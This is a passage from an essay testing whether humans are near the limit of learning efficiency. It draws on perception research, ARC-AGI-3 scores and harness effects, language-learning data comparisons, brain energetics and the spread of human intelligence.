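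The researchers also wrote a program that treats each character as a series of pen strokes and uses Bayesian reasoning to infer which strokes produced it. It did slightly better than people, with an error rate of about 3.3 percent. The program can't be treated as an ideal learner, because nobody had calculated the lowest possible error rate. But no learner could improve on people by more than 4.5 percentage points, which is strong evidence that people are near the limit on this task.

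The experiment is weaker evidence about efficiency, because the single example was not the only relevant experience. The participants had been reading and writing since childhood, and the program had studied drawings from 30 other alphabets. We would need to know how much of that earlier experience an ideal learner would have needed. The task also suits people very well, since someone who can write already knows how a hand moves a pen.

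### Where people fall short

Rahnev and Denison collected evidence that people fall short of the ideal and found shortfalls in virtually every class of perceptual task, including the skill Ernst and Banks tested, combining information from two senses. When people locate something by sight and sound, they may treat sight as more reliable than it is, and in several experiments they did no better with two sources than with one. Rahnev and Denison suspect that such failures are more common than they appear in the literature, because researchers in this area expect optimal results and may play down results that fall short.

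People also have trouble using base rates in perception. If one of two patterns appears more often, people learn to favour it when they are unsure, but usually by less than they should. Some studies found that this shortfall grows as the imbalance grows. In most comparisons, people adjust even less well when the patterns are equally common but a correct answer about one of them earns more money.

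Adjusting too little for the base rate can lower accuracy only slightly. Suppose two patterns are so hard to tell apart that someone who ignores the base rate is right 69 percent of the time. If one pattern appears three times as often as the other, an ideal observer who uses this fact will be right about 78 percent of the time. Someone who makes only half the ideal adjustment will be right about 76 percent of the time, less than two percentage points below the best possible result. Rahnev and Denison mention this small difference as one possible explanation for why people adjust too little, since it is hard to find the best strategy when many other strategies work nearly as well.

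People fall further short of the ideal when they judge how confident to be. They are usually overconfident about hard judgements and underconfident about easy ones. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau measured how well people's confidence ratings separated their right answers from their wrong ones, then compared this with the best that was possible given the information behind the answers. They estimated that people lost about 23 percent of that information when they rated their confidence, although other experiments have found losses ranging from none to considerably more than this.

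In everyday life, people also have to decide what evidence to look for, and they can choose badly. In a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, an experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, and the player proposes other triples to find out what it is. Many players suspect the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and test it with 8, 10, 12. The experimenter says yes, but this rules out very little, because the answer would be the same under many other rules, including the real one, which is any three numbers in increasing order. Proposing 3, 7, 20 would have been much better, because a yes would have shown that the suspected rule was wrong.

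Some tests that seem poorly chosen in the laboratory make more sense in everyday life. In another of Wason's puzzles, people have to check a rule such as "if P, then Q". Logically, they should examine cases where P is true and cases where Q is false, but they often examine cases where Q is true. Lieder and Griffiths cite Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who argued that examining those cases is a sensible way to look for information if P and Q are both rare, as they often are in real life.

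Suppose ten of the 200 guests at a wedding ate the mussels, ten fell ill, and we suspect that everyone who ate the mussels fell ill. We would learn far more by questioning the ill guests than the healthy ones. If the mussels were harmless, any particular ill guest would have only a one in 20 chance of having eaten them, so finding one who did would support our suspicion. A healthy guest who ate the mussels would disprove it, which is the logical reason to question the healthy guests. But 95 percent of all the guests didn't eat them, so we learn almost nothing when a healthy guest says she didn't either. Questioning the ill guests is therefore a sensible choice at the wedding, although the same habit would look illogical in Wason's laboratory.

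### Are people as good as a human brain allows?

An ideal learner pays nothing for thinking, whereas people have to think with a slow brain and a small working memory while the world moves on. Lieder (2020) defines human rationality with these limits in mind, as the use of strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. This is the bounded optimality of Russell and Subramanian, applied to the brain instead of a computer. The approach, known as resource-rational analysis, looks for the method h that maximises

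expected value of the result of h − expected cost of the time and mental effort h takes,

among the methods a brain can carry out. Lieder and Griffiths assume, for example, that people can count and recall memories but can't apply Bayes' rule directly. They don't suppose that anyone works out the best method on the spot. In their view, evolution, childhood development and experience have usually found a good one already.

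This can make some familiar errors look reasonable. Suppose a player presses one of two buttons in each round of a game. Button A wins in 70 percent of rounds, and B wins in the rest. The player should always press A, which wins 70 percent of the time. People instead tend to press A in about 70 percent of rounds and B in about 30 percent, which wins only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Lieder and Griffiths describe an explanation by Edward Vul and colleagues, who asked how many times people should simulate the outcome in their heads before choosing.

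In a simple version of the calculation, a player who imagines one round and presses whichever button wins in her imagination will press A 70 percent of the time, just as people do. If she imagines three rounds and goes with the majority, she will win about 61 percent of the time instead of 58. But suppose each imagined round takes one second and pressing the button takes two. She then wins between 11 and 12 rounds a minute with one imagined round and only about seven with three, so the less accurate method is better with these timings.

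A machine that could run a hundred simulations in the same second would win nearly 70 percent of its rounds, or about 14 a minute. The player has used her brain as well as she can, and the machine still beats her because it runs simulations faster. So even if people were perfectly resource-rational, this would support a bound only for human hardware, but premise 2 is about a bound on every learner.

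The calculation also depends on the assumption that the player has to simulate every round. If she could remember "always press A", she would need no simulations and would win 70 percent of the time. Whether her behaviour counts as optimal therefore depends on which mental operations we allow her, and a researcher who already knows how people behave can choose operations that make that behaviour optimal.

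In Lieder and Griffiths' method, when a model's predictions don't match what people do, the researcher revises the assumed limits or the assumed problem and tries again. This is ordinary scientific practice if independent measurements support the new limits. Without such measurements, almost any behaviour can be made to look optimal. Rahnev and Denison cite a mathematical result showing that, in Bayesian models, whatever rule people follow and whatever they want, some set of prior beliefs would make the rule optimal. They therefore consider it meaningless to say that human perception in general is or isn't optimal without specifying a set of assumptions.

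Researchers who use these models claim less than premise 2 requires. Griffiths (2012) replied to critics that the Bayesian framework is a way to generate hypotheses, "rather than an assertion that people are optimal", and treated the study of everyday predictions as a rare exception. Lieder and Griffiths write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are". They expect people to fall somewhat short, because evolution and learning are also constrained by limited information about which methods work best.

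Some evidence suggests that people could do better with the brains they have. In simple perceptual tasks where the aim is to earn as many points as possible in a fixed time, most people deliberate for too long, gaining little accuracy for the extra time. When targets are rare, as with tumours in mammograms or weapons in luggage, even trained doctors and airport screeners search too briefly and miss too many. A limit on mental capacity doesn't seem to explain those misses. Rahnev and Denison cite two studies in which people searched for longer and missed fewer rare targets after practising, with feedback, on images where targets were common.

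## Do machines now learn new tasks from less experience than people?

We can also test premise 2 by comparing people with other learners. If a machine can master a task with half the experience that people need, people can't be at the limit of learning efficiency for that task. But if every machine needs more experience than people do, people may be near the limit, or the machines may just be bad at learning.

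Much of the evidence comes from Chollet's own puzzles, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the average person scored 53 percent at most, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent in July 2026, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports.

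People and models taking ARC-AGI-2 see the same few examples, so the score measures how often they find the rule, not how much experience they need to find it. Some models had probably also seen many similar puzzles in training. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the numbers that ARC files assign to colours, although the prompt had not explained them.

### Games without instructions

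The third version is closer to what Chollet's argument is about. The foundation released this version in March 2026 as a set of 135 small games, which its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things, then plan a route to the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures, and the games wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

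The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player takes the first time they play a game, and doesn't count thinking between moves. In 2025, ARC Prize described this efficiency, and by extension intelligence, as "the conversion ratio between environment information and agent behavior". Chollet used almost the same words in his March 2026 posts, so ARC-AGI-3 is about as close to a direct test of his ratio as anyone has built.

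### Does credit stop at the human level?

The paper gives this formula for each level:

level score = [the smaller of 1.15 and h/a]²,

where a is the number of actions the machine took and h is the human baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. (With an even number of people, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two.) If the baseline is 20 actions and a machine takes 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25 percent. A level it doesn't finish scores zero.

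The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so no game's score can exceed 100 percent. The final score is the average over all the games.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the original rules set the baseline at the second-best of ten human players and gave a machine no bonus for beating it. ARC Prize soon loosened both rules. It explained in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that one lucky human run could set the baseline, and that a single poor level could spoil an otherwise excellent game.

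A machine can now earn slightly more than 100 percent on a level. The paper's text gives a maximum of 115 percent, although the formula as printed would allow 132. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about software for playing such games, describes the official scoring program as applying the cap after squaring, which also gives 115. If the baseline is 20 actions, a machine reaches the maximum with 18, and using only five would not raise its score. Anything above 100 percent can only make up for weaker levels in the same game.

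A full score therefore can't show how far a machine surpasses people. The forum commenter momom2 made this complaint, calling the metric close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a machine matches people. A full score is also well above what an average person gets. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. Presumably this is partly because testers who failed a level got no points for it, while the baseline includes only those who succeeded.

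### From half a percent to a full score

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the highest score among leading models was 0.50 percent, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6 under the revised rules. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the record grows too long, the harness condenses it, a step called compaction.

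In July, OpenAI had already found that these details greatly affected the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

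Astra's score depended more on memory than on extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7 percent in the Standard harness at the maximum setting.

The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's, but the Provider Adapter harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. Chollet expressed a similar view when OpenAI published Sol's results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer but ruled out software built for the benchmark.

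### Half as many actions

The raw action counts are more informative than the score because they have no cap. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

Taken at face value, this figure counts against premise 2. If some learner needs fewer than half the actions of a typical successful player, that player is at most about half as efficient as the best possible learner, which is far from Chollet's nearly round ball. But there are several reasons to be careful with the figure.

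Chollet's claim is about smart people, but the testers were ordinary members of the public. The foundation also recorded the fewest actions any tester needed on each level at first sight. Comparing Astra with the best tester on each level would test his claim better.

The count also mixes learning with planning. A player who understands the rules at once but takes a roundabout route can use as many actions as one who learns slowly and then plays perfectly. Astra kept compact, code-like notes on the positions of objects and the order of its next moves, so some of its lead may come from better planning. The foundation estimates the fewest actions needed by a player who already understood the game. An ideal learner would usually need more because it has to explore first, but nobody has calculated how many more.

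People also had less reason to limit their actions. The foundation paid them $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they took, and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes, so it made sense to press a key and see what happened instead of thinking for a minute first. Astra's run cost more than $300 a game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted. Its score doesn't count that computation, so Astra may have used a great deal of it in place of actions. This is consistent with Chollet's definition, which leaves out computing time.

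The most serious problem is prior experience. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, which introduces the benchmark series, warns that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data. Companies could have trained their models on games like these once the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5 and compares its ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

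Astra was also released after the format became public. If it had practised on thousands of similar games, the millions of actions it took in them would partly explain why it later needed few.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

The comparison looks very different if we count all the experience each learner has had. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text, uses an estimate that children hear between two and seven million words a year. At the higher rate, a child has heard about 90 million words by age 13.

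Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times as many as 100 million, a generous figure for the child. Someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 85,000 years to read them all.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learns chemistry, case law and dozens of languages. The BabyLM competition makes a fairer comparison by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2023) reports that, on the competition's own tests, the first round's winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Many of these tests check grammar, for instance whether a model gives a higher probability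 to "the dogs bark" than to "the dogs barks". These small models are far from being able to follow an argument about whose turn it is to wash up, which a 13-year-old can do.

They also had help that children don't get, since a model can go over the same text again and again. After the second round, in 2024, the organisers found that entries that used more computation generally scored higher. For the third round, they limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

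Yann LeCun objects to comparing words alone, because children also learn by seeing. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, as he estimates, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk fluently, so sight can't be essential for learning a language. Much of what a child sees must also be redundant, since a kitchen wall looks the same from one second to the next.

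So children are much better than today's machines at learning language from scratch. There is only a very rough estimate of how close they come to the least possible experience. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) calculated that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, mostly the meanings of words. English text carries about five bits per word, so 2.5 million words could in principle hold that much. A young adult who has heard 100 million words has heard 40 times as many. The real minimum could be much higher, because most speech contains little new information about the language. It could also be lower, because children get clues from what they see and do while others are talking.

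### Should evolution count as training?

One argument in the machines' favor is that evolution shaped children's brains over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model begins training with random numbers. If evolution's trial and error counts as human training data, the child's advantage may disappear.

Very little of this evolutionary experience could reach the child directly. The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which can carry two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The text used to train Llama 3 would fill tens of terabytes. Most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and none of it contains a sentence of English. So evolution can't have given the child a store of knowledge on that scale, though it may have supplied an excellent method of learning and some useful expectations about the world.

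Chollet's formula suggests a sensible way to treat both cases, which is to count the relevant knowledge a learner starts with, not the effort that went into producing it. The count would include whatever useful knowledge a child inherits and whatever a trained model has kept from its trillions of tokens. A Spanish speaker who picks up Portuguese in a few months isn't necessarily a better learner than a Japanese speaker who takes three years, because the Spanish speaker already knew much of it.

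The answer then depends on when we start counting experience. People need far less if we count from birth for the child and from the start of training for the model, but Astra needs less if we count from when each first sees an ARC game. To combine the two counts, we would have to know how much each one's prior knowledge helped in the games, which nobody has measured for either.

### Scoring against an ideal

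Even a fair comparison between people and machines wouldn't tell us how far people are from the bound. In March 2026 people had an enormous lead on ARC-AGI-3, but by September a machine was ahead. People hadn't become worse at learning, so their earlier lead showed how poor the machines were. Children's remaining lead in learning language may also reflect the weakness of machines, so it doesn't show that children are near the bound.

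Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by scoring language models against an ideal. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil describes the ideal as a system that flawlessly abstracts the key features of data and predicts everything that can be predicted. This system closely resembles Solomonoff's learner. In the tests, a model must continue short sequences and infer from data a rule that could have produced them. The sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 has a short rule, for example, but a list of dice rolls usually has none. The researchers use the theory of randomness to decide which failures to excuse.

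Zenil's team found that some newer models did worse than their predecessors. He thinks this is because companies tune their models to tests based on human intelligence, and he counts ARC as one of these. The finding suggests that progress on human-centred tests can overstate progress towards an ideal learner, though the interview appeared in June, before Claude Opus 5 and Astra.

We could learn a lot about premise 2 by giving this kind of test to people too. Zenil doubts that they would do well, since he considers people poor at logic and arithmetic and perhaps better at social intelligence. But this is only his opinion, since the test scored only machines.

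## Did evolution leave room for better brains?

Comparing people with today's machines can't show how near people are to the bound, so some writers have looked for a physical reason to expect that they are near it. Neurons, or nerve cells, evolved about 600 million years ago, and natural selection has acted on them ever since. If physics now prevents further improvement, people may be about as intelligent as anything made of neurons can be. That wouldn't establish premise 2, which also covers machines, but it would explain why human intelligence stopped where it did.

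### What happens when a brain grows

Douglas Fox argued for a limit in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011). The human brain is about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of the energy we burn at rest. In newborns, it uses 65 percent. Communication between cells uses 80 percent of the energy in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

Communication gets harder as brains grow. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that lie farther apart, so the axons (the fibres that carry signals between neurons) have to be longer. Signals take longer to travel down a longer axon unless it is also thicker. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40 percent faster, so doubling the speed takes about four times the energy. Thicker axons also take up more space, which pushes the neurons even farther apart. A cow's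 brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but Fox writes that the cow isn't any smarter.

Smaller parts would shorten the distances, but they would also be less reliable. A neuron produces its signals by opening ion channels, tiny protein valves in its membrane, and heat makes these valves open and close at random. A thick axon has so many valves that the random openings average out, but in a very thin one, a single opening can set off a false signal.

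Faisal and Laughlin (2007) modelled this on a computer in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*. In an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, false signals appeared about once a second. In axons narrower than 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres, they came so often that communication broke down. Noise also blurred the timing of real signals. Each signal carried about 3.5 bits of information at the start of the 0.2-micrometre axon, but only about 2.6 bits two millimetres further on.

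Real axons come close to this minimum. Some that carry pain signals are only 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres wide, and those that connect nearby cells in the cortex average 0.3 micrometres. So neurons can't shrink much further without becoming unreliable. Even so, Simon Laughlin told Fox that he doubts brains face any hard limit like the speed of light and thinks diminishing returns are more likely.

### A scaled-up primate brain

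Primates avoid part of this problem. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas and his colleagues found that most neurons in the primate cortex are hardly any larger in species with bigger brains. A primate species with twice the brain mass of another has roughly twice as many neurons, whereas a rodent species with twice the brain mass has only about 60 percent more. Fox reports that a rodent with 100 billion neurons, then the usual estimate for humans, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

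Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, lowered the estimated number of neurons in the human brain to 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. By Herculano-Houzel's count, the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. People have more neurons than other primates, about three times as many as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

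This makes the human brain look less like a finished design. If our ancestors became more intelligent largely by adding more of the same cells, the growth may have stopped because food was limited. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* reports that gorillas already have to eat for about eight hours a day to meet their brains' energy needs. One explanation is that cooking allowed people to support more neurons by making food easier to digest and increasing the calories they got from it.

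A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 400 kilocalories a day. If it had twice as many neurons, it would need roughly another 400, about as much as in 75 grams of chocolate. Needing that much extra food could have killed a hunter-gatherer in a bad winter, but most people who live near a supermarket could easily buy it.

We can't tell how much more intelligent such a person would be, because more neurons don't guarantee more intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The long-finned pilot whale is a stronger example. In his online essay *Brain Efficiency*, the engineer Jacob Cannell cites a count of about 37 billion neurons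 in its neocortex (nearly all of the cortex), compared with about 20 billion in people.

### Why didn't evolution make us smarter?

Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned this question into a test for proposals to improve human beings, which they called the evolutionary optimality challenge. A proposal is more plausible if its supporters have a good explanation for why the improvement hasn't already evolved. Bostrom and Sandberg had drugs and other human enhancements in mind, but the three kinds of explanation they allow also apply to machines.

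One reason evolution may have left room for better brains is that conditions have changed. Food was scarce when human brains evolved, and a baby's head had to fit through its mother's pelvis. Surgeons can now deliver babies by Caesarean section, and birth doesn't limit the size of a data centre.

Another reason evolution could have left room for better brains is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, which is different from what we want from a mind. A talent for proving theorems would have done little to help a hunter's children survive, so there was little pressure to improve it, even if improving it would have been easy.

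Evolution also can't produce every good design, because it works by small changes and each intermediate form has to survive. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert told Fox that evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years, which Fox compares to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. Engineers can discard the old design and start again.

Some evidence suggests that evolution has nevertheless found something close to the best design. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but that their circuits for tasks such as vision, smell and navigation share the same basic arrangement. In a later essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell adds that AI researchers have arrived at similar solutions, so he thinks there is little chance of a dramatically better approach. This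 convergence is good evidence that neural networks suit the problems animals face. But AI researchers partly copied neural networks from brains, so they didn't arrive at them independently. And two networks with the same basic arrangement can still differ enormously in ability, as those of bees and people do.

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig are more cautious about improving on evolution. They argue that people aren't already smarter because improving one mental ability often damages another. Stimulant drugs, for example, can help people who have trouble concentrating but may hinder people who already concentrate well, since someone too focused misses other things that matter.

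Many of these trade-offs come from having one small brain that must do everything, and a machine can avoid them by using separate systems for separate jobs. Others probably apply to any learner. A mind that readily sees patterns in a few examples will also see more patterns that aren't there. So trade-offs give us some reason to expect a limit to intelligence, but they don't show that people have reached it.

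Bostrom has also argued that people are only just intelligent enough to start a civilisation. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so our brains have had little time to improve since.

This reasoning has a gap, because people with bodies much like ours existed for well over 100,000 years before farming began. They may have been intelligent enough but lacked a stable climate or enough inherited know-how. Either way, the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation could be just below the maximum that physics allows, so the argument doesn't rule out a nearby ceiling.

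### How much thinking can 20 watts buy?

Physics sets a limit that doesn't depend on evolution. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. To erase a bit, a computer resets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Afterwards nothing in the computer records which it was, and the lost information has to leave as heat. The minimum energy is

k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so erasing one bit costs at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain that uses 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

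This limit is too loose to show how much computing the brain really does. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, the physicist Jared Kaplan compares such a calculation to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election.

Cannell estimates that the brain uses 10 watts (half the usual figure) and that its synapses, the junctions between neurons, handle perhaps 10^14 signals a second. That works out at 10^−13 joules per signal, enough to erase more than 30 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

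Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, concludes from figures like these that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that it is already close to the practical limit, for three reasons:

- **Reliability.** A bit that holds only the minimum energy flips at random, so a dependable one needs up to 50 times as much.
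- **Precision.** A synapse does more than switch on or off. It adjusts the strength of a signal, which Cannell treats as roughly equivalent to multiplying two eight-bit numbers. If moving charges represent the numbers, as in the brain, each multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single electrons).
- **Wiring.** Signals lose energy as they travel, and the brain contains an enormous length of wiring.

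By his figures, the synapses need at least 0.1 watts and the wiring needs up to about 1 watt. The brain's 10 watts would then be only about ten times the minimum.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a blogger who writes as DaemonicSigil disputed each step of the argument. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that keeps a bit stable, so making a bit reliable doesn't have to increase the energy needed to erase it. A digital circuit could multiply two eight-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, and no law of physics requires it to use the brain's method. Moving information doesn't require a minimum amount of energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

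The two minimums lead to very different conclusions. Cannell's 10^−13 joules per signal, or about 620,000 electronvolts, is about 100 times his own minimum for a synapse, leaving out the wiring, but about two million times DaemonicSigil's.

Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, the only kind that people now know how to build. He accepts that a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information and recovers its energy, could eventually do much better, but he doubts that anyone will build a practical one soon. This leaves much less to disagree about, since the brain may be close to the limit for conventional parts even if physics allows something far better.

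The views of two scientists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2020 are compatible in the same way, though they seem to conflict. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, the physicist Jess Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, Wolpert says the brain's huge energy consumption suggests that evolution has highly optimised how it uses energy. Evolution could have done so and still left the brain far from Landauer's limit, because it had only living cells to work with.

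### Why efficiency sets no ceiling for machines

Even if Cannell is completely right that no conventional machine can do much more computing per watt than a brain, a machine can use more watts. A machine drawing 20 megawatts has a million times the brain's power supply, so even if it were a thousand times less efficient, it could do as much computing as a thousand brains. People can't increase their brains' power this way, because getting 20 megawatts from food would take about 400 million kilocalories a day.

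Cannell doesn't deny this. He estimated that, once we know how the brain learns, a brain-sized AI could run on about a kilowatt or less, and that the world could power billions of them without greatly increasing its electricity production. At a kilowatt each, 20 megawatts would run 20,000. We can't tell from the energy calculation whether that much computing would produce one mind that reasons better than any person or 20,000 that reason about as well as we do. In either case, machines could have a large advantage in scale.

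Cannell's argument is stronger against a sudden takeoff. If an AI can't get much more out of the chips it has, it will need new ones to improve greatly, and factories take months or years to make them. But how much it can get out of its chips also depends on its software, and efficient hardware can run a very inefficient method. Most people need several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers with pencil and paper, while a pocket calculator does it almost instantly on a tiny fraction of a watt. Cannell concedes in a footnote that the brain is probably inefficient at tasks like this, which mattered little in our evolution. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post objects that Cannell's evidence about software comes mostly from vision and doesn't show that human reasoning in general is near a limit.

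### What do differences between people show?

People's brains differ much less than their achievements do. Yudkowsky drew a scale of intelligence on which the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, far above a chimpanzee and with a lot of room above them. If the scale is right, Einstein's brain is only a slightly better design than the village idiot's, and AI should pass through the human range very quickly.

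AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is much wider than this. On some measures, the best people are many times better than ordinary practitioners. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Machines have also taken a long time to cross the human range in several games. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to go from a rating of 1300, the level of an ordinary amateur, to 2800, the level of the world champion.

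How sudden this looks depends on where we start measuring. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs took 20 years to rise from below children to the top, but only the last six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein. He didn't withdraw his claim about the space above Einstein. AI Impacts leaves open how much space there is, and even a wide human range could end just below the limit of intelligence or far below it.

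Why people differ in intelligence may be more informative than how much they differ. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl because something in them is broken. Repairing a slow car might take an afternoon, but inventing the rocket car took centuries, so we can infer very little from the range of speeds about how hard it is to design a faster car.

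Grace suggests that harmful mutations may similarly cause many of the differences in human intelligence. These mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If they explain most of the variation, the most intelligent people are those with the fewest of them, and their abilities show how well the human design can work but not what a different design could do.

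Genetic studies suggest that nobody has a nearly faultless version of even the existing human brain design. In 2018, the geneticist Jeanne Savage and her colleagues compared the DNA and test scores of about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome with a statistical link to intelligence, nearly all with tiny effects. Many more probably remain undiscovered, because the variants they measured predicted only about 5 percent of the variation in scores.

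The physicist Stephen Hsu has argued that someone with the better version of every relevant gene would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. If 10,000 coin tosses determined a person's intelligence, with each head adding the same small amount, the average person would get 5,000 heads, and the standard deviation would be 50. Only about one person in 30,000 would get 5,200 heads or more, which is four standard deviations above average. Someone with 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 1,600 at 15 points per standard deviation.

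The figure of 1,600 shouldn't be taken literally, because IQ ranks people against each other and nobody knows what a score that high would mean. Some of the statistical links between genes and IQ also reflect upbringing, since parents usually raise the children who inherit their genes. And the calculation assumes that the genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed, but they may not.

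Animal breeding shows that such effects can add up to large changes, though with harmful side effects. Breeders combined many small genetic differences to produce meat chickens that, by 2005, grew to more than four times the weight of a 1950s breed at the same age. Many of these birds have trouble walking.

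## How tight are the human limits on speed, working memory and recall, and do machines escape them?

Chollet's third premise is that tools can give people faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. People have tight limits on all three. But today's language models also have limited memory and imperfect recall, so their advantage over people is smaller in some areas than his list suggests.

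### How fast do people think?

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on information at about 10 bits a second in almost everything they do. Ten bits are enough to pick one option out of about 1,000.

Typing is their simplest example. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information on average. (After "happy birthd", the next two letters tell a reader almost nothing.) The typist's rate is therefore

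2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second.

Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people also type fewer than 120 words a minute. The New York Times (2024) gives an average of 51, or about 4 bits a second.

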